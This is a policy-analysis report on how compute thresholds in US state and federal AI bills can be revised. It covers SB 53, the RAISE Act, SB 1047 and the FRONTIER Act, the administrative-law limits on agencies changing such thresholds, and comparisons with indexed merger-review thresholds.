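| California SB 53 | Legislature, advised by the Department of Technology | Either | Yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027 | In force |
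| New York RAISE Act | Legislature, advised by a new state office | Either | Yearly report from 2028 | In force from 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature, advised by the emergency management agency | Either | Yearly report from 2029 | In force from 2027, in part from 2028 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Congress, on a proposal from the Energy Secretary | Either | When the Secretary makes a proposal | Introduced in 2025 |
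| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | No deadline | In committee in September 2026 |

### Two agencies that could have moved the number

Executive Order 14110 gave an agency more freedom to change its threshold than any later American text. The order, as quoted in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, required the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions under which developers would report to the government, "and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis". The 10^26 figure applied only until the department did so. Because the power covered the conditions as a whole, Commerce could have replaced training compute with another measure, which the officials who had to use MTOPS for a decade could not do.

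The placeholder also included a much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The protein model ESM3, trained with about 10^24 operations, would have exceeded it. The three state acts have no equivalent and cover only models trained on broad data.

President Trump revoked the order before Commerce had replaced the placeholder threshold. A power to update thresholds that comes from an executive order lasts only until a president revokes the order.

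The final version of SB 1047 would have written a narrower power into statute. California's Government Operations Agency would have had to issue regulations by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, updating two thresholds, initially 10^26 operations for training a model and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning one the law already covered. If the agency had missed the first deadline, the initial thresholds would have stayed in force until it acted.

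A new Board of Frontier Models would have had to approve each change. The Governor would have appointed five of its nine members, including one from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would have chosen the other four. No member could have held a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

The updated thresholds had to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The agency had to consider similar federal thresholds, comments from outsiders, and the compute used to train any "covered models" that looked likely to cause such harm. The last factor excluded the best evidence for lowering the threshold, which would be a dangerous model below it, because such a model was not a covered model. The agency could still have considered that model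 under its general duty to reflect the scientific literature.

The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, has published two incompatible accounts of whether a regulator could update the compute thresholds in a California AI bill. *Legal Considerations* describes a regulator that could set and adjust them. Arnold and Bernardo wrote in April 2025 that updating was "notably absent" from the final draft, apart from an adjustment for inflation. The first account is right, because the text that the California Legislature passed required the agency to update both compute thresholds every year. Arnold and Bernardo's description fits only the bill's dollar amounts.

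One of those amounts, the $100 million cost condition, would have made lowering the training compute threshold almost pointless. On the earlier estimates, a run of 10^26 operations costs at most $58 million in January 2027, so lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered no additional runs. The agency could have exempted models by raising the threshold far enough, but the legislature would have had to amend the cost condition to cover cheaper models.

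### Review without the power to amend

SB 53 leaves changes to its definitions to California's legislature. Early drafts would have let the state's Attorney General change them by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer every year, and report on whether and how to update them. It could recommend replacing compute with something else, which the agency in SB 1047 had no power to do, but its recommendations have no legal force.

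The act's guidance favours raising the threshold. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the Department must keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", whereas SB 1047 had tied its thresholds to the risk of critical harm. If the leading models used 10^27 operations and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 turned out to be dangerous, the Department would have a clear mandate to recommend a higher threshold, but it would have to rely on the act's general purposes to recommend a lower one. The legislature seems to have accepted this, since its findings leave the regulation of dangerous models that are behind the frontier to future legislation.

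The Department must also prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training. A compute number meets these criteria better than a capability test. If Congress adopts its own definition, the Department must follow it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow.

The Department also doesn't receive the most useful evidence. Developers send incident reports and summaries of their risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the incident reports on to other agencies but doesn't have to. The Office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents every year from 1 January 2027, but the Department's first recommendations are due by the same day. Developers don't have to report incidents involving models below the threshold, so the state may learn little about the models that would justify lowering it.

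No review had appeared by early December 2026, as far as public records show. In August, the state's list of required reports, the California Department of Technology's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed a due date of 1 January 2027 and no filing.

Under the amended text (New York State Senate, 2026), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report from 2028 with "recommended updates to this article, if any". The office does not have to consider the compute threshold in particular. But it also receives the incident reports, so it should have better evidence than California's Department of Technology.

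The New York office can also make rules to implement the act, including additional reporting requirements for developers. The provision granting this power doesn't mention the act's definitions. *Legal Considerations* explains that a regulation can usually clarify a definition in a statute but can't override it. For example, the office could probably specify how developers should count operations spent on failed training runs, but not replace 10^26 with 10^25. It can therefore add to developers' duties without a vote in the legislature but can't extend them to smaller models.

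Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar reporting clause. It requires the state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, to recommend any updates by 1 January 2029 and every year after that. A separate bill of the same name, which a state senator introduced in February 2026, would have required the state's technology department to review the definitions specifically.

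The state thresholds could diverge because the first reports are due in three different years. If California raised its threshold to 10^27 in 2028, a developer with a model trained on 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer have duties there. It would still have them in New York and Illinois, so the change would save it little unless those states also raised their thresholds.

### The federal proposals

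The bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 initially sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A joint resolution needs a vote in both houses and normally the President's signature, just as a new law does, so the Secretary's proposal would only give Congress a finished text to vote on.

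The FRONTIER Act would let an official change the thresholds alone. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

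Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "increase, by rule" the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The public could comment before any increase. The bill sets 180-day deadlines for three other sets of rules but none for raising the thresholds. Every developer that trained a model above the compute threshold of 10^26 operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Larger companies, identified by their revenue and AI spending, would also need outside audits.

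Arnold and Bernardo list three obstacles to updating thresholds: companies fear unpredictable changes, legislators fear that agencies will extend their own reach, and agencies may lack the expertise. The bill addresses the legislators' fear, because an Under Secretary who can only raise the threshold can't use that power to bring in new companies. If lawmakers mainly worry that a fixed number will cover too many developers, the bill provides a remedy with little risk of overreach.

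The bill's power to increase the threshold doesn't address algorithmic progress, and mistakes would be hard to correct. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27 in 2028, and a year later testers find that models trained with 3 × 10^26 operations can plan serious cyberattacks. A power to increase the threshold probably doesn't include a power to restore the old number, so Congress would have to pass a law. The states couldn't easily fill the gap either. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute, the bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including those in the three state acts.

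A higher threshold would also weaken the bill's emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a model below the new threshold would presumably no longer count as a frontier model. The Canary Institute wants the bill changed so that the Under Secretary can lower the threshold instead of raising it. That would fix the problem with algorithmic progress, but only Congress could then exempt the growing number of developers above 10^26. Letting the Under Secretary move the threshold either way, within limits set by Congress, would address both problems.

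The institute also points out that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation or a fixed term. The bill would provide no money for the office. SB 1047 had more checks on threshold changes because a board that included both industry and safety experts had to approve them.

Anthropic's June 2026 framework starts lower, at 10^25 operations, but according to Quartz (2026), it would require independent testing only from developers with more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development spending. If the bill that Anthropic drafted later kept these conditions, Sacks's warning about most of Silicon Valley would be much weaker, because few start-ups earn or spend that much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined further legislation in November 2026, but it is unclear whether it would have the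 same scope.

The federal government has a voluntary testing framework that lets it examine leading models before release. It has reportedly published no compute threshold for the framework. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Officials can therefore change which models they ask to examine without a vote, a consultation or an announcement. This is the fastest arrangement, but developers can't tell in advance whether officials will want to test their models, and outsiders can't check whether officials picked the right ones.

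### What legislators gain and lose by keeping the decision

When legislators set the threshold, voters can hold them responsible for who is regulated. A legislature can also change the duties along with the threshold. It could lower the threshold to 10^25 operations and require only a short notification from the newly covered developers. The agency in SB 1047 could have changed the thresholds but not the duties, so it would have had to choose between covering a small developer fully and leaving it out. Some legal challenges that can defeat an agency's definition also don't work against a threshold set by statute.

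Relying on the legislature to change a threshold causes delay. California's legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the Governor signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. Suppose that in March 2027, testers find that a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations gives real help with biological weapons. The Department of Technology's next report is due by 1 January 2028. If it recommended a lower threshold and the legislature moved as fast as it did on SB 53, the change would take effect in January 2029. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a developer would by then need only about 5 × 10^24 operations to build such a model, and a threshold set just below 4 × 10^25 would miss it.

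Of the other texts, only Executive Order 14110 would have let an agency cover the model on its own, and then mainly to require reports. SB 1047's agency could have lowered its compute threshold by January 2028, but the model would have cost roughly $10 million to $23 million to train, far below the law's cost condition. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to change the law to cover the model.

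Legislators don't have to wait for a yearly review, and they can move quickly when they agree. New York's original act had a $100 million cost condition and covered distilled models, according to Maldonado. On 8 January 2026, a senator introduced a bill to remove both provisions, and the Governor signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing with legislative leaders on how to amend it, so much of the bargaining had probably happened before January. A proposal to cover more companies would meet more resistance.

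Legislators can also ignore a recommendation. SB 53 doesn't require them to vote on the Department's report or explain why they rejected it, and New York's act doesn't either. Either state could require a vote within, say, 90 days of each report. Legislators would still decide, but they could no longer keep an outdated threshold without voting on it.

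## How far does US administrative law let an agency move a threshold?

An agency can move a threshold as far as its statute clearly allows, if it follows the rulemaking procedure and gives good reasons. No federal safety law contains a compute threshold yet, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose that from January 2027 an act of Congress requires developers of "frontier models" to test them for dangerous capabilities, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. In January 2029, the agency administering the act concludes that models trained with 10^25 operations are now dangerous too and decides to lower the threshold to that figure.

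### How long the change takes

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires a federal agency making a rule to publish its proposal, let the public comment, respond to the comments and publish a final rule. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, or 60 days if it has a large effect on the economy. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* estimates that reaching a final rule takes several months to several years.

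The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews important rules. It checks their costs and benefits and coordinates the views of other departments. This review typically adds several months. A 1993 executive order gives the office 90 days for each review, with a possible extension, and the office usually reviews the proposal and the final rule separately.

The table shows a fast case and a slow one. The times for drafting and revising are assumptions.

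| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Gather evidence and draft the proposal | 3 months | 12 months |
| White House review of the proposal | 1 month | 4 months |
| Public comments | 1 month | 3 months |
| Answer the comments and revise | 3 months | 12 months |
| White House review of the final rule | 1 month | 4 months |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 1 month | 2 months |
| Total | 10 months | 37 months |

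The new threshold would therefore apply from November 2029 in the fast case and from February 2032 in the slow one. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a figure that was right in January 2029 would be 2.5 times too high by November 2029 and about 30 times too high by February 2032. The agency could reduce this error by proposing several figures at once, each with its own starting date, so that the public comments on the whole schedule.

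A rulemaking can take years without being an extreme case. In 1992 Congress told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for small electric motors if they were feasible and worthwhile. According to the Fourth Circuit's *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. United States Department of Energy* (2011), the department took its first formal step in July 2006, published a proposal in November 2009 and issued the final rule in March 2010. The court ruled on the manufacturers' challenge in August 2011, and manufacturers had until March 2015 to comply.

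### Faster routes

An agency can skip the public comments, the waiting period or both if it shows "good cause", meaning that the usual steps would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". *Legal Considerations* gives an AI-related example from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security waived the 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced chips to China.

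The invented agency would have a good argument if testers had just found that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could help someone make a biological weapon. Gradual algorithmic progress would be a weak argument, because the agency could have started the ordinary procedure years earlier. Courts tend to read the exception narrowly because an agency could otherwise create its own emergency by waiting.

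Export controls can be changed faster because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts them from the notice-and-comment requirement and the usual form of court review. If the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to control exports of models trained with more than 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, it could publish the change and apply it the same day. But this power covers only exports and related activities, so the bureau couldn't use it to make an American company test a model that it sold only to Americans.

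Congress can also shorten the procedure in the statute. It could limit the comment period, set a deadline for the final rule or exempt threshold changes from White House review.

### Whether the statute gives the agency this power

Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, even if they would have chosen another. The Court abolished this rule in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can learn from the agency's view but don't have to follow it.

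Congress can still leave a choice to an agency. In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court cited a nuclear safety law that requires companies to report substantial safety hazards, "as defined by regulations which the Commission shall promulgate". Under such a law, a judge checks only that the agency stayed within the limits of its power and reasoned properly. Legal Planet (2024), an environmental law blog, predicts that grants of this power will be among the easiest to recognise when they use the word "define", and suggests that similar words such as "delimit" would also work.

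The hypothetical agency can lower the threshold if the act says that it "shall define 'frontier model' by rule and may raise or lower the threshold". If the act sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and doesn't mention changes, the agency can't lower it, because a regulation can't override a statute. The FRONTIER Act's power to "increase, by rule" would be just as clear, but it wouldn't let an agency lower the threshold.

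The difficult case is a statute, like the one in the motor case, that describes what it covers in words and doesn't specify who settles the details. Congress had defined a small electric motor as a general-purpose motor built in one of the smaller frame sizes listed in an industry standard, but had stated no horsepower limit. The department's rule covered motors of up to 3 horsepower. The manufacturers' association argued that the limit was 1 horsepower or less, depending on the motor's design.

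Two of the three judges found the definition ambiguous and accepted the department's reading as reasonable, saying it didn't have to be the only permissible one. The third thought the text clearly favoured the manufacturers. Today the court would have to choose the better reading, and *Legal Considerations* expects the department would be less likely to win. Congress had told the department to set efficiency standards for small motors but hadn't told it to define small motors. The motor rule may be safer than a new rule of the same kind because, according to Legal Planet, rules upheld under the old approach keep some protection.

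Now suppose the AI act defines a frontier model as "a highly capable model trained with a very large amount of computation" and tells the agency only to set testing standards. In 2027 the agency reads this definition as more than 10^26 operations, and in 2029 it changes its reading to 10^25. *Loper Bright* makes the change hard to defend. The Supreme Court said that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it, and that an agency's reading is especially useful if it dates from that time and has stayed the same, which isn't possible when the threshold is designed to move.

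The agency could reply that the meaning of "very large" hasn't changed, only which models fit it. That would be a reasonable argument for raising the threshold as training runs grow, but a poor one for lowering it, because 10^25 operations become smaller every year relative to the largest runs.

A similar problem would arise if Congress copied the equivalence clause from the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 and an agency published the equivalent amount of compute each year to help developers. *Legal Considerations* warns that developers could challenge those figures unless the statute expressly let the agency set them.

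### When the number replaces the law's own test

A clear power to define a term doesn't let an agency choose any number. American overtime law exempts people who work in an executive, administrative or professional capacity, as "defined and delimited" by the Labor Department. The department has included a minimum salary in the definition since 1938. In 2019 it raised the minimum from $455 to $684 a week, and a restaurant owner sued. Perkins Coie's *The White-Collar Wage War* (2024) reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the department's power to set such a minimum.

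Two months later, in *State of Texas v. United States Department of Labor* (2024), a trial judge in the Eastern District of Texas struck down the next increase. The new rule had raised the minimum salary to $844 in July 2024 and would have raised it to $1,128 in January 2025. By the department's own figures, 38% of the salaried white-collar workers below the higher minimum had duties that would otherwise have made them exempt. The judge held that salary had displaced the test Congress chose, which was based on workers' duties. For decades, the department had tried to set the minimum low enough to exclude no more than about a tenth of qualified workers in the lowest-paid regions and industries.

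A compute threshold is open to the same challenge if the statute also sets a separate test. Suppose the statute covers models that "pose a serious risk of mass casualties" and lets the agency define them. If the agency lowers the threshold to 10^25 operations and most of the newly covered models turn out to be harmless, a developer could argue that the agency has replaced the statute's risk test with a compute test. The agency would answer that a first filter is supposed to catch some harmless models. Congress can avoid the dispute by making the compute figure the legal test and giving risk as the reason for changing the figure.

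The overtime rule would also have raised the minimum salary automatically every three years from July 2027, using recent earnings data and without new public comments. The statute requires the department to define the exemption "from time to time by regulations". The Eastern District of Texas read this as requiring active rulemaking, with notice and comment. On that reading, an agency with a similar statute couldn't adopt an index once and let it change the threshold from then on. The agency could argue that the public had already commented on the formula, and one trial judge's opinion doesn't bind other courts. Congress would remove this risk by putting the formula in the statute.

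The history of this exemption also shows that giving an agency the power to update a threshold does not guarantee that it will. In 1975 the Labor Department adopted interim salary levels until it could complete a study. It never completed the process, and the interim levels stayed in force for 29 years.

### Whether the change is a "major question"

Courts look for especially clear wording in a statute when an agency claims power over something of great economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first called this the "major questions doctrine" in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* in 2022. It held that the agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants didn't let it push the whole country away from coal.

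In February 2026, the Supreme Court rejected the tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The law lets the President "regulate" imports during an emergency, but six justices held, with three dissenting, that this doesn't include taxing them. Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough, so the ruling strengthens the doctrine less than its result might suggest.

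Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the three who relied on the doctrine, compared the emergency law with statutes that do let the President set tariffs. Those statutes mention duties explicitly, and they contain limits, such as a maximum rate of 15% for 150 days, or require an investigation first. Roberts treated such limits as evidence of how Congress normally delegates important powers. A statute that let an agency move a compute threshold between two stated limits would resemble those tariff laws much more than the emergency law.

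A tenfold cut in the threshold is probably too small to count as a major question if the only duty is testing. On Kumar and Manning's median forecasts, the cut would add 84 models by the end of 2028. If testing cost $1 million per model per year, the total would be $84 million a year. The compliance costs in *West Virginia* ran to billions of dollars, and another case about cancelling student loans involved $430 billion. In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024, on Justia), the Fifth Circuit didn't consider the 2019 overtime rule a major question, even though the rule removed the overtime exemption from about 1.2 million workers.

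The answer could change if a company needed a licence to train or sell a model above the threshold. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical licensing law under which an agency uses a compute threshold for ten years and then adds a capability test to cover a new kind of efficient AI system. A sceptical court might say that Congress never clearly approved this extension, even though the statute let the agency set the "technical conditions". An agency that has only changed the compute figure is in a stronger position, since Congress would have expected it to do so.

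### Whether Congress gave enough guidance

Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't simply hand an agency its constitutional power to make laws. A statute satisfies the doctrine if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the courts have accepted very vague principles, such as an instruction to be "generally fair and equitable". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

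Some justices want a stricter test. *Gundy v. United States* (2019) concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration rules applied to people convicted of sex offences before the law was passed. The Court upheld the law, but Justice Gorsuch wrote in dissent that Congress must make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies only the details. Under that test, a law that directed an agency only to "update the threshold as needed" might fail, because Congress would not have decided whether the threshold should follow danger, the frontier or the regulator's workload.

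The Supreme Court declined to tighten the test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided 6–3 in June 2025. A statute lets the Federal Communications Commission collect money from telephone companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and others. The challengers objected that the statute set no maximum, but the Court replied that it limited the amount by requiring it to be "sufficient" for the purposes Congress had listed.

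A threshold law therefore doesn't need upper and lower limits to be constitutional, as long as it states a purpose that can guide the agency. The limits are still worth including because they help with the major questions doctrine, and because a later Court could adopt Gorsuch's view.

### Whether the agency's reasons hold up

Even an agency with clear power must explain its choice and address the obvious alternatives. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had dropped a rule requiring cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts because it doubted that the seat belts would do much good. The Supreme Court found the decision arbitrary, partly because the government hadn't considered requiring airbags alone.

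The invented agency would have to explain why it chose 10^25 instead of, say, 3 × 10^25, and why it didn't give the newly covered developers lighter duties. It would also have to defend its view of algorithmic progress. A tenfold cut after two years implies that efficiency improved by about 3.2 times a year. That rate is within all the published intervals discussed earlier, although some of the central estimates are much higher. Judges usually accept an agency's choice between credible technical estimates, so the agency could probably defend this rate if it responded to criticisms of each method. It would have more trouble if it ignored those criticisms or chose the rate only because it produced a round number.

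In the motor case, both sides and the court also agreed that if the larger motors fell outside the statute, the entire rule had to be set aside. The department had justified the standards by their combined effects on all the motors, so its figures no longer supported a rule for the small ones alone. An agency lowering a threshold should therefore calculate the costs and benefits separately for each range of compute. If a court then decided that the rule couldn't cover models between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations, it could leave the rest of the rule in force.

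### Formulas, open powers and private indexes

The design of a threshold largely determines how much an agency has to defend in court.

| Design in the statute | What the agency decides | Likeliest challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Formula with a named official data source | Arithmetic | A mistake in the calculation |
| Fraction of the largest training run | Which runs count and how large they were | Too little evidence for the estimate |
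| Power to move the number within limits, for a stated purpose | The new number | Weak reasons |
| Bare power to "update" the definition | The number and perhaps the measure | Lack of power, guidance or good reasons |
| Private index as published each year | Little or nothing | Unlawful transfer of power to a private body |

A formula written into the statute is the legally safest option because Congress has already made the policy decision. The agency may not even need to take public comments each year, since they are arguably "unnecessary" when it has no choice to make. These advantages hold only if the agency also has no choice about the data. If it has to measure algorithmic progress itself, it must choose the tests and comparison models, and developers would sue over those choices instead of the threshold.

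Using a private group's index would avoid those choices but create a constitutional problem. Suppose the statute divides 10^26 by the efficiency gain a private research group publishes each January. The group could decide which companies had legal duties by revising its method, and it would answer to neither voters nor the President. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, with the miners' agreement, set binding wages and hours for the rest of the industry.

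A private body can still do the calculations if an agency makes the decision. In *Consumers' Research*, a private company estimated how much money the subsidy programme needed. The Court found no unlawful delegation because the company was subordinate to the Commission, which made the final decision. A threshold law could use a private index in the same way if an official had to check the figure, could reject it and was responsible for the result.

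Congress can also adopt a private standard as it exists on a particular date, which gives the private body no continuing power. The motor statute did this by citing the 1987 edition of the manufacturers' standard. That edition described only open motors as general-purpose, while later editions included enclosed ones. Environmental groups wanted the department to regulate enclosed motors, but the department decided that the 1987 edition governed. A statute that cited the 2027 edition of an AI index would likewise remain tied to that edition's tests after they stopped distinguishing between models.

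The association that sued the department had written the standard, but the Fourth Circuit gave the association's interpretation no special weight. If an AI industry group wrote the index for a threshold law, it could likewise end up in court arguing for the reading that suited its members.

### The committee veto in the SCALE Act

The SCALE Act, the bill on chip exports to China, has a legal defect in its clause on changing the performance measures. Under the bill as introduced in the House, either the House Foreign Affairs Committee or the Senate Banking Committee could stop the Commerce Secretary from modifying or removing a measure. The committee would only have to object in writing within 90 days that the change would undermine the act.

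The Supreme Court rejected a similar arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. An immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, to stay in the country. The House of Representatives then cancelled that decision under a statute that let it do so by its own vote. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the President. That reasoning also bars a single committee from overruling an official.

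A chip company could sue if a committee stopped the Secretary from removing a measure that kept the company's product off the market. The court would probably strike down the committee's veto, but it would then have to decide whether the Secretary's power survived without it. In *Chadha*, the rest of the law survived. The SCALE Act has no clause saying what should happen if part of it is invalid, and a court might conclude that Congress wouldn't have given the Secretary this power without the veto. In that case the original measures would stay, much as MTOPS did, until Congress passed a new law.

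Congress has kept writing committee vetoes into laws since 1983. Agencies often respect them anyway, because the same committees influence their budgets and powers. A lawful alternative is to require the agency to report a change and wait before putting it into effect, as the supercomputer law did for six months. Congress can use that time to pass a law blocking the change. The SCALE Act already requires 90 days' notice, so it would lose little if its veto were removed.

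### Abandoning a threshold

An agency also has to follow a procedure when it drops a threshold. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it wouldn't enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concluded that this announcement was itself a rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record on 18 May 2026.

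The Congressional Review Act requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to GAO before it takes effect. Congress then has 60 days to use a special procedure to disapprove the rule. Commerce argued that it had only begun repealing the Diffusion Rule and was using its ordinary discretion over enforcement. GAO agreed that the planned repeal wasn't final, but held that the refusal to enforce the rule was final. The refusal applied to every company and removed licensing duties that the rule would otherwise have imposed.

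GAO contrasted Commerce's announcement with a year in which the Education Department did not report borrowers to credit bureaus for missing student loan payments. Those borrowers' obligations hadn't changed, because payments were still due and interest still built up. Commerce's announcement let exporters act as if they had no obligations.

The Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations when GAO decided the case, because Commerce hadn't taken the steps needed to repeal it. GAO can't order Commerce to enforce the rule. But GAO's reasoning would also apply to an agency that raised a threshold informally, for example by announcing that it would ignore all models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The agency would have to send that announcement to Congress, and a later administration could resume enforcing the old threshold unless the rule had been amended.

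### Wording that would probably survive

A statute could give the invented agency the power it needs as follows:

> (a) A "frontier model" is a model trained with more than the number of operations set by the Secretary under this section. The number is 10^26 until the Secretary changes it.
>
> (b) The Secretary may by rule raise or lower the number, within the range 10^24 to 10^28, so that this Act covers models likely to materially help cause mass casualties. The Secretary shall consider test results, changes in training efficiency and the cost to developers.
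>
> (c) If training compute no longer identifies such models reasonably well, the Secretary may by rule define them by another measure.
>
> (d) The Secretary may use an index prepared by others but shall independently determine each change.
>
> (e) The Secretary shall allow 30 days for comments and issue a final rule within 120 days of the proposal. The rule takes effect 60 days after the Secretary reports it to Congress. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs shall not review the rule.
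>
> (f) On specific evidence of imminent danger, the Secretary may change the number immediately for up to 180 days.
>
> (g) If a court sets aside part of this section or of a rule under it, the rest remains in force.

Paragraph (a) makes the number the legal test, so a developer couldn't argue that the number had displaced some other test in the statute. Paragraph (b) expressly grants the power, states its purpose and limits it, which addresses the concerns in *Loper Bright* and *Gundy* and makes a major questions challenge difficult. Paragraph (c) is the most vulnerable to legal challenge because it lets the agency change the kind of model the law covers. Congress could omit paragraph (c) to avoid that risk, but then only new legislation could replace a failed measure.

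If the agency took three months to draft its proposal and met the deadline, the cut to 10^25 would apply about nine months after the agency started work. That is a month sooner than in the table's fast case and 28 months sooner than in its slow case. Developers could still challenge the agency's reasons in court.

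## What do self-adjusting thresholds in merger review, tax and other fields show?

Formulas that Congress wrote into statute have adjusted the threshold for merger review since 2005 and income tax brackets since 1985. Both formulas update dollar amounts, which would otherwise go out of date as prices rise and the economy grows. Other laws tie their thresholds to a population, a group of competitors or the best product on sale.

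### Merger review

Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a large merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department. They then usually wait 30 days while officials look for harm to competition. The deal's size determines only whether officials examine it, so the size threshold is a first filter, like the compute thresholds in AI laws.

The US threshold for reporting mergers was fixed for more than two decades. Companies above a certain size had to file if the buyer would hold more than $15 million of the other company's shares and assets, or at least 15% of them. During the merger boom of fiscal year 2000, officials received a record 4,926 filings, according to the FTC and Department of Justice's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2000* (2001). In December 2000, Congress dropped the percentage test, raised the dollar threshold to $50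 million and ordered yearly adjustments from fiscal year 2005.

The adjustment follows gross national product (GNP), the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year, including the effect of inflation. The rule in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* amounts to this:

threshold = $50 million × GNP in the latest year to 30 September ÷ GNP in the year to 30 September 2003

The first column of figures comes from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2005). The second comes from the FTC's notice for 2026, which Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026) summarises.

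| | First adjusted year | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GNP relative to the base year | 1.061 | 2.678 |
| Threshold | $53.1 million | $133.9 million |
| Publication | 31 January 2005 | 16 January 2026 |
| Start date | 2 March 2005 | 17 February 2026 |

The FTC has almost no discretion in adjusting the merger-review threshold. Each year it adjusts the original $50 million using GNP figures from the Commerce Department, and it must publish the result by 31 January. Companies can calculate the new threshold themselves as soon as the GNP figures are out. The yearly changes have been small, unlike the irregular jumps in the MTOPS threshold for computers.

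A merger can take months, so the threshold may change while a deal is in progress. The FTC (2026) applies the threshold in force on the day the deal closes. A $130 million deal closing on or after 17 February 2026 needed no filing, even though it was above the old threshold of $126.4 million. The filing fee, however, depends on the schedule in force when the companies file. A company that has filed to buy shares has a year from the end of the waiting period to cross the threshold named in its filing, even if the FTC raises that threshold in the meantime.

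Using the closing date rarely hurts anyone, because the threshold usually rises, and when it does, a delay can only remove a duty. The threshold fell in 2010 and 2021, after recessions, but only by 2% or 3%. If a compute threshold fell by two-thirds a year, applying the threshold in force when training ended would bring some developers under the law halfway through a run.

Merger filings fell to 2,376 in fiscal year 2001, which the FTC and Department of Justice (2002) attributed largely to the higher threshold. The FTC reported 1,187 the next year. The merger boom was also ending, so the threshold doesn't explain the whole fall.

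*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) found that after the increase, investigations of deals that no longer needed a filing fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that companies also structure deals to stay below the threshold. Similarly, each time a frontier-relative threshold rose, developers that no longer had to test their models might stop doing so.

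Britain's merger threshold was not indexed. From 2003, the competition authority could review a purchase if the target company's UK turnover exceeded £70 million. The authority had to keep the figure under review, and a minister could change it by order, but it stayed the same for more than 21 years. The law firm BCLP reports that Parliament then raised it to £100 million from 1 January 2025.

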